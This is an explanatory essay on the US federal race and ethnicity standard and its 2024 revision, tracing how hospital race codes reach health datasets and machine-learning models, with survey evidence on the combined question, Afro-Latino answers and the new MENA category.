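# US federal race and ethnicity categories, health data, and the models trained on them

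## What the federal race standard is and how it reaches a training set

Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (SPD 15) is the US government's standard for federal data on race and ethnicity. It contains the categories that federal agencies use when they ask people about race, and rules for asking the question and publishing the answers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and paperwork, issued the directive in 1977 and revised it in 1997 and 2024.

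Most Americans know these categories from the census, and hospitals ask about race in much the same terms. States collect the hospitals' records, and a federal agency assembles many of them into research files. Developers can use these files to build machine-learning models, which find patterns in past patients' records and apply them to new patients. Who counts as White or Hispanic in such a model therefore depends partly on decisions OMB made for other reasons, and partly on how clerks, state officials and database staff converted the data.

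### Why OMB wrote a standard

The reasons were mostly legal. From the 1960s on, federal agencies had to enforce civil rights laws on employment, schooling, housing, lending, health care and voting, and they needed counts to do it. An official who suspects a company of turning away Black applicants has to compare its payroll with the local population, which only works if the company and the census define "Black" the same way.

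According to the history in OMB's *Recommendations From the Interagency Committee* (1997), 25 officials from agencies that collected or used racial and ethnic data began drafting common definitions in 1974. OMB and three other agencies then agreed to try the draft for at least a year. In June 1976 Congress passed a law calling for statistics on people of Spanish origin, and on May 12, 1977 OMB issued the final categories for use across the federal government. The drafters also decided that an agency could divide a category into finer groups as long as these could be combined back into the standard ones, a principle that has outlasted their list.

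OMB's *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977) defined four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. Hispanic origin was an ethnicity, which a person could have "regardless of race". The definitions were largely geographical. For example, a White person was someone with origins in Europe, North Africa or the Middle East. Agencies could ask about race and Hispanic origin separately, which OMB preferred, or use a single list of five categories that included "Hispanic" and "Black, not of Hispanic origin". The two formats produce different data, since a Black Dominican is recorded as both Black and Hispanic when the questions are separate but only as Hispanic on the single list.

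The 1977 directive gave people of mixed ancestry one category, the one that best matched the person's "recognition in his community", which points to how other people see someone. The directive names no preferred method for identifying a person's race, although Data Foundation's *Fact Sheet*, like many accounts, credits it with making people's own answers the norm. In 1988, OMB proposed requiring self-identification and adding an "Other" race, but it dropped the idea after the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the federal health department and large corporations objected.

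Pressure to revise the categories returned after the 1990 census, because immigration and interracial marriage had produced a population that the four races described poorly. After a four-year review, OMB published *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* in October 1997. It split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two, which raised the number of races from four to five. Native Hawaiians had made up about 3 percent of the old category, so officials could learn almost nothing about them from its averages. OMB expected them to make up about 60 percent of the new "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander" category.

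The 1997 standard required forms to ask the Hispanic question before the race question when people answered for themselves. Forms also had to let people choose more than one race, but without a "multiracial" box. OMB now stated a preference for self-identification, with an exception for cases such as death certificates. It kept a combined list for observers, now with six categories. Agencies had until January 1, 2003 to convert their existing forms. The 2024 standard has since merged the two questions, added a Middle Eastern or North African category and required more detail, but files built under the 1997 rules keep their original structure.

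### The limits OMB put on it

OMB has never presented the categories as science. In 1977 it warned against reading them as "scientific or anthropological in nature", and OMB (2024) calls them sociopolitical constructs that "are not an attempt to define race and ethnicity biologically or genetically". The race field in a patient's file therefore holds an answer to a question about social groups. That answer may correlate with income, neighborhood, diet, ancestry or the way doctors treat the patient. If a model predicts better with the field than without it, the improvement could come from any of these.

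SPD 15 requires agencies that collect race data to use the common categories, but it doesn't require any agency to do so in the first place. Any duty to collect race data comes from another source. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), for example, once imposed one through a separate policy that required its agencies to collect the standard categories in all their data systems unless exempt, partly because those agencies had been using the categories incompletely.

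The common categories apply to federally sponsored surveys, to federal administrative and grant records, and to the civil rights reports that companies and state or local governments send to federal agencies. An agency needs permission from OMB's regulatory office to depart from these categories. SPD 15 applies to private hospitals mainly through reports that federal agencies require.

### Whose answer the record holds

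Two records can list the same category based on very different evidence. OMB distinguishes four ways of obtaining a person's race and ethnicity. In self-report, people state their own. In proxy reporting, someone who knows the person answers for them, as a daughter might for an unconscious father. In record matching, someone copies the answer from an existing file on the same person. In observer identification, someone looks at the person and judges as best they can. OMB wants self-report wherever possible and accepts the other three methods where it is not.

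OMB noted in 1997 that a mother is likely to report her own race for a birth certificate, while a mortician, physician or funeral director often fills in the race on a death certificate. Statisticians calculate a group's death rate by dividing its deaths by its population, which they estimate from census answers. If a man calls himself American Indian on the census but a funeral director records him as White on his death certificate, he is counted in the American Indian population but his death is counted as a White death, which makes the American Indian death rate too low.

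An analyst who knows how the agency collected the data can at least allow for this. OMB requires agencies to record the collection method for statistical surveys. For administrative data, the kind hospitals mostly produce, it asks for this record only "whenever feasible".

### One patient's answer, from the form to the file

Suppose a woman of Lebanese descent goes into a California hospital, and a registration clerk asks about her race and ethnicity. She does not have to answer, and if she cannot, a relative may answer for her.

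The clerk types the reply into the hospital's electronic health record (EHR), the digital file on each patient. The software is the first place where a federal rule applies, and the rule binds its maker. Under ONC's *§170.315(a)(5) Patient demographics and observations*, a criterion from the federal office that certifies health-record software, a certified product must be able to store every race a patient gives, and also a refusal. The same office's list of data that systems should be able to exchange, ONC's *Patient Demographics/Information*, names two required vocabularies for race, one of them OMB's. Finer codes exist too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built CDC_PLACEHOLDER

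 its *Race and Ethnicity Code Set Version 1.0* (2000) on OMB's minimum categories and a more detailed set from the Census Bureau. ONC has been cutting back the certification program, and ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* marked the demographics criterion for revision, not removal.

Next, the hospital must report her stay to the state. According to the National Research Council's *Eliminating Health Disparities* (2004), the core hospital billing form did not include race, but 27 states collected it through their own fields. California does so by regulation. Under the *California Inpatient Data Reporting Manual, Eighth Edition* (2023) from HCAI, the state's health data department, hospitals can report one code for ethnicity and up to five for race. The manual lists Lebanese as an example under White, so her answer becomes E2 (not Hispanic) and R5 (White). "Lebanese" has no code of its own,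 so the state does not receive that detail.

California's list follows the 1997 standard closely, but states choose their own lists. Data Equity Coalition's *State Advocacy Toolkit* (2026) urges states to align with the 2024 revision, which suggests that the revision does not bind them automatically. The Medicare agency's guidance (CMS, 2024) also provides an example rather than a requirement. It lists the 1997 categories as its "basic" standard for race and adds that the list creates no duty to collect any data.

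From the state the record can pass to the Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project, a partnership of federal, state and industry bodies under the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Since every state has its own codes, AHRQ converts them into one field with six values. Its conversion table for emergency department files takes the same California codes that the inpatient manual lists, with these results:

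| Patient's answer | California codes | AHRQ's value |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanese | E2, R5 | White |
| Lebanese and Mexican | E1, R5 | Hispanic |
| White and Vietnamese | E2, R5 and R2 | Other |
| Samoan | E2, R4 | Asian or Pacific Islander |
| A race outside the list | E2, R9 | Other |

Apart from "Other", these are the five categories of OMB's combined list from 1977. The 1997 revision added a separate Pacific Islander category and allowed multiple answers. California's codes include both changes, but AHRQ's omit them. The conversion can also change while patients' answers stay the same. For example, AHRQ counted Hawaii's code for Portuguese as Hispanic until 2024 and has counted it as White since.

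A developer might then obtain the National Inpatient Sample, a research file that AHRQ draws from the states' inpatient data. AHRQ's *Overview of the National (Nationwide) Inpatient Sample (NIS)* reports that the file covers about 7 million hospital stays a year, which represent more than 33 million nationally. Since the 2012 data, the file has had no state or hospital identifiers, so the developer cannot look up which code list produced a given "White" or "Other". The developer must sign a data use agreement, but SPD 15 places no duty on a private company that trains a model. The developer uses the six values because they are in the file. The set of participating states changed for 2023, and AHRQ removed the race field from that year's data.

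### What a developer does with the field

A model might, for example, estimate a patient's chance of returning to the hospital within 30 days. An algorithm works out the model's settings from past records, called training data. The label in each record is the outcome the model should predict, which here is whether the patient came back, not the patient's race. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a recorded trait, such as everyone whose race field reads "Black". The race field can enter this work in three ways.

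When race is an input, the model uses it along with age and diagnosis to calculate an estimate. Two patients who match in everything else can receive different estimates because their race codes differ. The Lebanese patient is coded as White, so she gets the estimate for a White patient regardless of what she told the clerk.

The developer can also leave race out of the calculation and use it afterwards to test the model. In a subgroup audit, the developer groups patients by recorded race and compares the model's errors across groups, such as the share of returning patients it rated as low risk. A wrong race code doesn't change a patient's estimate, but it causes the result to be counted in the wrong group. The 2023 National Inpatient Sample cannot supply the race data needed for this test.

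Finally, developers can use race to describe the sample or correct its balance. If a group makes up 5 percent of the training data and 10 percent of the population, the developer can give each of its records a weight of 2 (10 divided by 5) and every other record a weight of about 0.95 (90 divided by 95). Survey statisticians do something similar. OMB gives the example of the National Health Interview Survey, which uses census figures to adjust for people who did not respond and to weight its estimates. The calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same group. If the population figures count Middle Eastern people separately but the hospital file records them as White, their share of the file is unknown, so the developer can't calculate a weight for them.

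## What the 2024 revision changed and the evidence for it

OMB published its second revision of SPD 15 in March 2024, after a review that began in June 2022 and drew more than 20,000 public comments. The largest change was merging the Hispanic and race questions, mainly because so many Hispanic people could not or would not answer the old race question. The main dispute is over how the merger affects the count of people who are both Hispanic and Black.

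### The text of the standard

OMB now requires federal forms to offer seven minimum categories. Under six of the seven, forms must also offer detailed categories:

| Minimum category | Required detailed categories |
|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | None, but a space to write in a tribe or people |
| Asian | Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean, Japanese |
| Black or African American | African American, Jamaican, Haitian, Nigerian, Ethiopian, Somali |
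| Hispanic or Latino | Mexican, Puerto Rican, Salvadoran, Cuban, Dominican, Guatemalan |
| Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) | Lebanese, Iranian, Egyptian, Syrian, Iraqi, Israeli |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian, Samoan, Chamorro, Tongan, Fijian, Marshallese |
| White | English, German, Irish, Italian, Polish, Scottish |

These are the largest groups within each category according to the 2020 census. OMB chose them by size because agencies often cannot publish figures for small groups without losing precision or exposing individuals. Each list ends with "Another group", which agencies should replace with a write-in space where they can.

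The question on the form is "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" The instruction is "Select all that apply" or, if the form has write-in spaces, "Select all that apply and enter additional details in the spaces below." A single tick is a complete answer, so someone who ticks only Hispanic has finished, whereas on the old form they would still have had a separate race question to answer.

The federal staff who drafted the revision, known as the Working Group, wanted to let each agency choose its own detailed categories. OMB overruled them because that would make data from different agencies hard to compare. An agency can still ask OMB's regulatory office for permission to collect only the seven minimum categories if the extra detail isn't worth the burden or the risk to privacy. It can also ask to use different detailed categories, as long as they can be combined into the seven. It needs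 no permission to use the list from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. Observers who judge race by sight don't have to record the detailed categories.

The seven categories have equal standing. Forms may not label some as races and others as ethnicities, and tables may not count Hispanic people by a different rule from everyone else. The rule for tables is aimed at the common practice of counting every Hispanic person as Hispanic and sorting only the remaining people by race. Agencies did this in most civil rights reports, and AHRQ does the same in its hospital files.

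OMB also made two smaller edits that affect who is counted in each category. It cut "regardless of race" from the definition of Hispanic, and it no longer limits the American Indian category to people with a tribal affiliation or community attachment. It refused to allow a "prefer not to respond" box, although answering is nearly always voluntary. "Some Other Race" remains an option only on the decennial census and the American Community Survey, where Congress requires it.

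### The case for a single question

OMB argues that many Hispanic people don't identify with any category in the old race question, and that the two-question format is the reason. It also argues that a single question gets answers closer to how they see themselves and doesn't disadvantage any other group.

According to OMB, 43.5 percent of people who identified as Hispanic in the 2020 census, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or were counted as Some Other Race alone. A typical case would be a man who marks "Mexican" on the Hispanic question and finds no race on the next question that he recognizes as his own. He skips it, or ticks Some Other Race and writes "Mexican" again.

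OMB describes the problem as one that has grown since 1980, but it did not grow between 2010 and 2020. *Spotlight on U.S. Census Bureau Research to Inform Discussions*, by two Census Bureau officials (Jones and Ramirez, 2023), gives a total for 2010 that is practically the same as the total for 2020. Over that decade, the share of Hispanic people who left the race question blank fell from 13.0 to 8.1 percent, while the share in Some Other Race alone rose from 30.5 to 35.4 percent.

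Other figures changed far more. The share of Hispanic people who reported White alone fell from 47.4 to 17.6 percent, and the share recorded as both White and Some Other Race rose from 2.7 to 28.6 percent. Much of this probably reflects changes in the bureau's form and coding rather than in how people identify, so the old format was not a stable baseline either. In 2020, the bureau coded someone who ticked White and wrote "Mexican" underneath as White and Some Other Race.

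The bureau tested whether the format was to blame by giving different formats to similar people in the 2015 National Content Test. The test covered a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million housing units, including some in Puerto Rico, and the bureau sampled smaller groups more heavily so that it could compare them. Of the full sample, 51.9 percent responded. Households received either the two old questions, a single question with write-in spaces, or a single question with tick boxes for detailed groups. The bureau also varied the instructions and terms, and included a MENA category in half of the designs.

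Blank answers were mostly a problem on paper. Bentley and Jones (2017), who presented the results for the bureau, report that 27 percent of Hispanic respondents skipped the separate race question on paper forms. Only about 2 percent skipped it online, where the software prompted people once if they tried to move on without answering. The single question reduced blanks further, but the prompt had already removed most of them.

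A prompt can't reduce the number of people who choose Some Other Race, since they have already answered. The question format made a large difference to that number, and an independent experiment found the same. Flores, Telles and Ventura (2024), in *New OMB's Race and Ethnicity Standards Will Affect How Americans Self-Identify*, surveyed 7,350 adults through the polling company YouGov between July 2023 and March 2024. They randomly gave each person either the 2020 census questions or a single question modeled on OMB's 2023 proposal. The table shows the percentage of people in each category. The columns add up to more than 100 because people could choose several categories.

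| Category | 2015 test, two questions | 2015 test, one question | Flores and colleagues, two questions | Flores and colleagues, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 78.6 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 68.4 |
| Hispanic | 11.3 | 12.3 | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| Black | 8.3 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Some Other Race | 10.2 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 1.2 |

The two samples differ in makeup, so the useful comparison is within each pair of columns. The share identifying as Some Other Race falls nearly to zero in both samples. The White share also falls, which Flores and colleagues trace to Hispanic respondents, of whom 62.4 percent also identified as White on the old form and 28.9 percent on the new one.

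Part of the improvement comes from a change in what counts as a complete answer. A person who reported only being Hispanic had missing or unusable race data on the old form, but the new form treats that response as complete. According to Bentley and Jones, roughly 70 percent of Hispanic respondents ticked only Hispanic on the single question. For a researcher who wants to know whether Hispanic patients are Black, White or American Indian, the new form may therefore leave a larger gap than the 43.5 percent that prompted the change.

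Whether this is a loss depends on how those people would identify if asked in more detail, which the bureau did in follow-up phone interviews. It selected roughly 75,000 respondents, about one in eight, and 56.5 percent of them took part. The interviewer began with an open question about race, ethnicity or origin, then asked for a yes or no on each major category, and asked a further question of anyone who had said yes only to Hispanic. The bureau treated the result as the person's "true" identity and compared it with the original form. Jones and Ramirez report that Hispanic respondents' form and interview answers matched more often when the form used the single question with tick boxes than when it used the two old questions. They also report that the interviews confirmed that most of these people preferred to answer "Hispanic alone".

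This is good evidence about how people describe themselves, though it comes from people willing to answer twice. It is weaker evidence for hospital forms, because the bureau's tests compared census forms, which include a Some Other Race box, and most of the measured gain came from fewer people marking that box. Most other federal forms are not allowed to include it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Question Format*, a page on the revision's website, acknowledges that less is known about how the two formats compare without the box.

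### Afro-Latino respondents

Opponents of the merger mainly disputed the claim that no other group would lose by it. They worried about Afro-Latinos, people who are both Black and Latino. On the new form, a Black Dominican woman can tick both Black and Hispanic, but she can also tick only Hispanic, and no separate race question follows.

In 2015, the bureau sampled extra households in parts of New York City and elsewhere, partly to compare Afro-Latinos' answers across question formats. It found no significant difference in how many Hispanic respondents also identified as Black, and the number was slightly higher on the single question with tick boxes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023), a coalition that defended the single question, cited this result against the critics.

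The Working Group then held cognitive interviews, in which people fill in a form and explain their answers to an interviewer. It recruited people who had ticked both Hispanic and Black on a screening form. According to OMB, about half of them ticked only Hispanic on the single question.

The interviews can't show that the new format caused people to change their answers, because answers to race questions vary from one occasion to the next. Any group recruited for having ticked two boxes will include some people who usually tick one, and some of those would have dropped a box on the old form too. To isolate the format's effect, the interviewers would have needed a second group who answered the old questions.

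The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. *Cognitive Interview Evaluation of a Combined Race and Ethnicity Question* (Willson and Schoua-Glusberg, 2024) describes 150 interviews for the National Center for Health Statistics. Only six people described their background as both Black and Hispanic, and four of them ticked only Hispanic. One had grown up in a Hispanic household and said she identified most with that culture. Another saw herself as Dominican above all. Two men from Venezuela had concluded that Americans expect a person to choose one race.

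Flores and colleagues had a comparison group, and they found a decline in Black identification among Hispanic respondents. Of those who had told YouGov before the experiment that they were Hispanic, 4.9 percent identified as Black on the two old questions and 3.0 percent on the single question, a statistically significant difference. Each group had about 1,200 Hispanic respondents, so the difference amounts to about two dozen people. The fall in the Black share of the whole sample, from 13.5 to 13.0 percent, was too small to distinguish from chance.

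American Indian identification dropped more steeply, from 9.1 to 3.6 percent of the same Hispanic respondents, which the researchers had not expected. The bureau's own results may show a small sign of the same effect. Jones and Ramirez list American Indians among the groups whose numbers did not change in 2015, but the table above shows a fall from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

The 2015 test was far larger than this experiment, but Flores and colleagues point out that the bureau pooled its published results for 12 versions of the single question, none of which matched OMB's wording. The bureau has not released the underlying data. The evidence conflicts, and while a modest loss of Afro-Latino answers seems plausible, its size on the final form is unknown.

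Many critics object more to the concept than to the numbers. In their view, race reflects how a society sorts people by appearance, while "Latino" describes a shared origin. A Black Cuban and a White Cuban have the same ethnicity, but a landlord or doctor may treat them very differently. The afrolatin@ forum, a nonprofit that campaigned against the merger, said in a statement to the Amsterdam News that listing race and ethnicity side by side portrays Latinos "as a population without racial differences". The Afro-Latino Coalition's *Changes to Directive No. 15*, a comment on behalf of more than 40 organizations and 200 scholars, also opposed the single question. One Census Bureau statistician left the agency partly over the issue and explained why in UT Austin News' *Census Bureau's Proposal Threatens Integrity of Race and Ethnicity Data* (2023).

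The sociologist Nancy López of the University of New Mexico, who called OMB's decision disappointing, also wants forms to ask about "street race", meaning the race that strangers would take a person to be from skin color, hair and facial features. She and her colleagues propose this question in the brief *Latino Is Not a Race* (Nuñez, Silver and colleagues, 2024). It would measure the perceived race that people act on when they discriminate, which is largely what civil rights enforcement is about.

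OMB replies that respondents themselves don't agree on which categories are races. It tells agencies to call all seven "race and/or ethnicity" categories and leaves the distinction to the person filling in the form. Telles (2018), a co-author of the experiment that found the decline, wrote that separate questions go against the way Latinos understand race and ethnicity, which many consider the same thing. But Telles also wrote that how others perceive a person's race is worth recording.

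The critics are right that the single question yields less information about race among Hispanic people, but the old form did not necessarily measure appearance well. It also asked people to describe themselves, and more than two in five Hispanic people gave no usable race on it. Street race also doesn't always lead people to tick the Black box. One Afro-Latina in the Willson and Schoua-Glusberg interviews ticked only Hispanic because "Black people don't consider me Black."

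OMB merged the questions anyway and put research on Afro-Latino answers on its list of priorities.

### What one added sentence did

OMB's 2023 proposal told people to select all that apply and then added, "Note, you may report more than one group." The drafters meant the note to encourage people with several backgrounds to say so. The Working Group kept it in its final recommendations, but OMB reports that in later testing the note led to a "sizeable decrease" in the number of people who selected more than one category. OMB gives no figure for the decrease, but it removed the note from the standard.

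The bureau had tested the same note in 2015 and viewed it favorably. But in that test, the old instruction told people to mark one or more boxes, while the new one told them to mark all that apply and also included the note. Bentley and Jones report that the new version did better for people with several backgrounds, but the change to "mark all that apply" could have helped enough to hide the harm from the note.

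Interviews hadn't revealed the problem either. *OMB Race and Ethnicity Cognitive Testing* (2024) reports 100 interviews in which participants understood the instructions well. Willson and Schoua-Glusberg, whose form included the note, found that most people paid little attention to the instructions. Researchers can detect an effect like this only by giving two otherwise identical forms to large random groups. OMB doesn't explain why the note backfired. One guess is that "you may" only gives permission, while "select all" is an order.

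The note also complicates the Afro-Latino dispute. Flores and colleagues based their single question on the 2023 proposal and describe its instructions as the same as those OMB adopted in 2024, but OMB had removed the note in between. If the form in their experiment included the note, some of the decline they measured may come from that sentence rather than from merging the questions.

Other small changes have had large effects. Flores and colleagues cite two surveys by the Pew Research Center. In 2014, 24 percent of Hispanic respondents identified as Afro-Latino or Afro-Caribbean when the question offered examples such as "Afro-Peruvian." In 2021, 12 percent did so when asked a shorter question without those examples. Some of the gap may reflect the years between the surveys, but it seems too large to come only from people changing how they identify.

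The subject of a form can also affect which categories people choose. One woman told Willson and Schoua-Glusberg that her family was Black, White and Native American. The interview also covered COVID-19 and cancer screening, so she assumed its purpose was medical and ticked only Black, "just to keep it simple". A patient registering at a hospital might well do the same.

### Three ways to count multiple answers

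Agencies have to decide where to count people who tick several boxes. OMB describes three approaches and encourages agencies to use one or more of them.

Suppose 100 people fill in the new form. Ninety tick one category: 50 White, 17 Hispanic, 13 Black, 6 Asian, 2 MENA, 1 American Indian and 1 Pacific Islander. The other ten tick two: 5 Hispanic and White, 2 Hispanic and Black, 2 American Indian and White, and 1 Black and White.

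| Category | Alone or in combination | Most frequent combinations | One multiracial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| Hispanic | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| Black | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Asian | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| MENA | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| American Indian | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pacific Islander | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hispanic and White | | 5 | |
| Hispanic and Black | | 2 | |
| American Indian and White | | 2 | |
| All other combinations | | 1 | |
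| Multiracial and/or Multiethnic | | | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 100 | 100 |

The "alone or in combination" approach counts people once in every category they ticked. The two Afro-Latinos are in both the Black and the Hispanic row, and the total is 110 because ten people appear twice. This approach suits questions about everyone who might share an experience, such as a raised risk of a disease. But the groups overlap, so comparing the Black and Hispanic rows doesn't compare two separate sets of people.

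The "most frequent" approach counts each person once and gives common combinations their own rows. The agency sets the cutoff for what counts as common, which in this example is two people. This approach preserves the most information, but it produces many small groups. Agencies may not publish figures for groups so small that the data become unreliable or identify someone.

With a single multiracial group, the table is short and adds up to 100, but it puts the two Afro-Latinos together with the people who are American Indian and White. It also shrinks some groups, so that of the three people who ticked American Indian, only one remains in that row. OMB warns that more than half of American Indians and Pacific Islanders may be counted only in the multiracial group, and says agencies should use this approach only alongside one of the other two.

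The older civil rights practice would instead count all 24 people who ticked Hispanic as Hispanic and leave 13 in the Black row, so the Afro-Latinos would appear only as Hispanic. The 2024 standard prohibits this practice because it treats Hispanic differently from the other categories in the same table.

The counting method can even determine whether a new form appears to change the results. Gallup researchers Marlar, Schreiner and Maese tested the old and new questions on 46,933 members of the company's panel in May 2024 (*Asking About Race and Ethnicity*). When they counted everyone who ticked each category, the Hispanic share barely differed, at 7.4 percent with the old questions and 6.8 or 6.9 percent with two versions of the new one. When they put everyone with several answers into a single multiracial group, the share counted as Hispanic alone was 0.1 percent with the old questions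 and more than 4 percent with the new. This method counted almost every Hispanic person who had answered the old race question as multiracial, because it treated their Hispanic and race answers as two categories.

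## The Middle Eastern or North African category

The 2024 standard added only one category, MENA, and most of the people in it used to count as White. They generally choose MENA when a form offers it. The category's boundaries, its size and how its members' health differs from that of White patients are less certain, because researchers have had to identify MENA people through substitutes such as birthplace.

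### The official definition

OMB counts people as MENA if they have origins in the "original peoples" of the Middle East or North Africa. Its definition gives six examples, which are Lebanese, Iranian, Egyptian, Syrian, Iraqi and Israeli, and the write-in space adds Moroccan, Yemeni and Kurdish. The definition of White now mentions only Europe.

OMB chose these six examples by population size, as it did in the other categories. In its 2023 proposal, OMB had instead aimed for balance, with two Arab nationalities from the Middle East, two from North Africa, and two non-Arab nationalities. The switch to population size replaced Moroccan with Iraqi, so Egyptian is now the only North African example.

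The definition refers to peoples, but the examples are nationalities. An Israeli whose grandparents came from Poland, for instance, matches one of the examples but does not obviously fit the definition. OMB acknowledges that its categories rely heavily on nationality, which it considers only one part of identity, and it declined to publish a full list assigning every nationality to a category. People filling in a form with tick boxes decide for themselves whether the category applies to them.

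### Why OMB waited until 2024

*Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived* (Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores, 2022) traces the old classification to a 1944 ruling that everyone from the region was legally White. Earlier immigrants had sought that status because it helped them qualify for citizenship.

By the 1990s, community groups wanted an Arab or Middle Eastern category, partly so that agencies could monitor discrimination against their communities. The Office of Management and Budget (1997) rejected the request because the groups did not agree on who belonged in the category. Some defined it by a shared language and others by geography. OMB called for more research and, in the meantime, pointed to the ancestry question on the census long form, which went to a sample of households.

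The Census Bureau eventually defined the category by geography. To prepare for its 2015 test, it collected definitions of the region from 15 organizations, including universities and federal agencies, and kept every country that appeared in more than half of them. The bureau's *MENA Forum Summary and Appendices* sets out the 15 lists. The resulting working definition had 19 nationalities, from Moroccan to Iranian, and 11 broader terms and groups that cross borders, such as Kurdish, Assyrian and Amazigh (Berber). *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity* (Jones and Bentley, 2017) also lists 12 groups that some people might consider MENA but that the bureau left out, among them Afghans, Armenians, Somalis, Sudanese and Turks.

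A majority vote among 15 lists is a workable rule and gave the bureau a definition it could test, though a different set of organizations could have produced a different boundary. The bureau's report on the test recommended a separate category, but in 2018 officials decided to leave it off the 2020 census because they said it needed more research. When OMB asked the public again in 2023, nearly all the comments on the subject were in favor.

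### Arab, Muslim and born in the region

People often use "Arab" or "Muslim" as if they meant the same as MENA, and health researchers often use birthplace in its place. Each of these selects a different set of people, as four invented cases illustrate:

| Person | Fits the MENA definition | Arab | Muslim | Born in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan-born grandson of Lebanese Christians | Yes | Usually | No | No |
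| Persian Muslim woman born in Iran | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ohio-born Muslim of Pakistani descent | No | No | Yes | No |
| Swedish engineer's daughter born in Kuwait | No | No | No | Yes |

"Arab" mainly refers to language and culture, and Iranians are mostly not Arab. They were the largest group among people who reported only a MENA identity in 2020, at 413,842, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Lebanese, Iranian and Egyptian Populations Represented Nearly Half of the MENA Population* (2023). A study of Arab Americans therefore leaves out the largest group in the category. Sudan and Somalia belong to the Arab League, but OMB names neither nationality as MENA. In The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. updates how it classifies people by race, ethnicity*, the head of the Arab American Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the new category but said she had "deep concerns" that it would still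 undercount Arab Americans.

Religion is also a poor guide to who is Middle Eastern or North African. The census doesn't ask about it, many Americans of Lebanese or Egyptian descent are Christian, and about one in five American Muslims is Black.

Ancestry comes closest to OMB's definition, but survey answers about it depend on what people choose to write. The grandson in the table might answer "Lebanese", "American" or nothing at all. Whether he ticks the MENA box also depends on which group he thinks he belongs to today, so he could report Lebanese ancestry and still tick only White.

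### Hard cases in the 2015 test

Bentley and Jones report that among people who gave a MENA answer anywhere on the 2015 test form, nearly 80 percent used the MENA box when the form had one. When it didn't, about 85 percent gave their answer under White. In follow-up phone interviews, some people called themselves MENA who had not done so anywhere on the form, even when it had the box. The presenters suggest that the term was new to them, or that people of mixed background had reported a different part of their background on the form.

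The test also included the groups on the edge of the region. The table compares three of them with two nationalities from the bureau's working definition. The figures for the edge groups come from OMB, and those for the two nationalities come from Bentley and Jones.

| Group | In the working definition | Usual answer without a MENA box | Chose MENA when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian | Yes | White, about 80% | 85% |
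| Algerian | Yes | White, over 96% | over 80% |
| Armenian | No | White, 90.8% | 12.6% |
| Sudanese | No | Black, 98.4% | 8.0% |
| Somali | No | Black, 96.2% | 0.0% |

The gap between the groups is wide, and OMB relied on it when commenters asked the agency to name Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese as MENA. OMB replied that most people in these three groups had not chosen the category, and that agencies should keep studying how they prefer to identify.

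The Somali result of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test form listed "Somali" as an example under Black, which showed Somali respondents which box to choose. The forms without a MENA box also listed "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" under White, which probably raised the share of MENA people who chose White. The final standard keeps Somali as a required detailed category under Black, so future data will be collected with the same prompt.

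Armenians had no such prompt, according to the examples Bentley and Jones describe, but about one in eight chose MENA. The share who chose White fell from 90.8 to 79.0 percent, almost as much as the MENA share rose, so most of those who chose MENA seem to have switched from White instead of adding a second answer. Two Armenian siblings can therefore end up in different categories on the same form. If a hospital keeps only the main category, nobody can later tell that both are Armenian.

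OMB decided how to treat other borderline groups without much discussion. It gives "Afghan" as an example write-in answer under Asian and doesn't mention "Turkish" under any category.

### Whether MENA Americans are seen, and see themselves, as White

The 2015 test showed which box people choose, but not whether others see them as White. Maghbouleh and colleagues ran online experiments on both questions in the summer of 2021.

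In the first experiment, each participant read ten profiles of fictitious people and classified each one as MENA, White or Black. The researchers randomly varied the person's name, religion, language, occupation, skin color and ancestry to measure the effect of each trait separately. They used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 421 non-Hispanic White adults and 333 adults who had identified as Middle Eastern, and a second platform, Lucid, to recruit another 329 people who had at least one grandparent born in the region.

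Ancestry had the largest effect on whether participants classified a person as MENA. Compared with a fully European background, Lebanese and Syrian ancestry made White participants 36 percentage points more likely to choose the category and Middle Eastern participants 51 points more likely. Describing the person as Muslim instead of Protestant added 8 to 11 points. White participants associated the category with medium skin, while Middle Eastern participants associated it with both light and medium skin.

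These results show that White Americans recognize MENA as a distinct group when they have a label for it. They are weaker evidence about everyday treatment, since a landlord or a registration clerk usually doesn't know where someone's grandparents came from. The traits a stranger can notice, such as a name or a language, had smaller effects, between 5 and 20 points. A clerk who judges by sight will probably miss many light-skinned MENA patients.

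The second experiment repeated the bureau's comparison. Participants described themselves on a form with or without a MENA box and could tick several categories. On the form without the box, 80 percent of the Prolific group identified as White, 15 percent as Some Other Race and 6 percent as Asian. On the form with the box, 88 percent identified as MENA, 11 percent as White alone and none as Some Other Race alone.

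The 88 percent figure is probably too high for the whole population, because everyone in this group had already told Prolific that they were Middle Eastern. The Lucid group is a fairer test, since its members qualified through their grandparents rather than their own identity. Their answers were more varied, although the MENA box again sharply reduced the number who ticked only White. Both groups were volunteers rather than random samples, and the researchers treat the differences between subgroups as preliminary.

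Those differences are large, however. With the two groups combined and the MENA box on offer, 6 percent of Muslims and 25 percent of Christians ticked only White. The choice also varied by generation:

| Generation | Only MENA | MENA and White | Only White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 60% | 16% | 13% |
| Children of immigrants | 76% | 11% | 5% |
| At least one parent born in the US | 18% | 32% | 25% |

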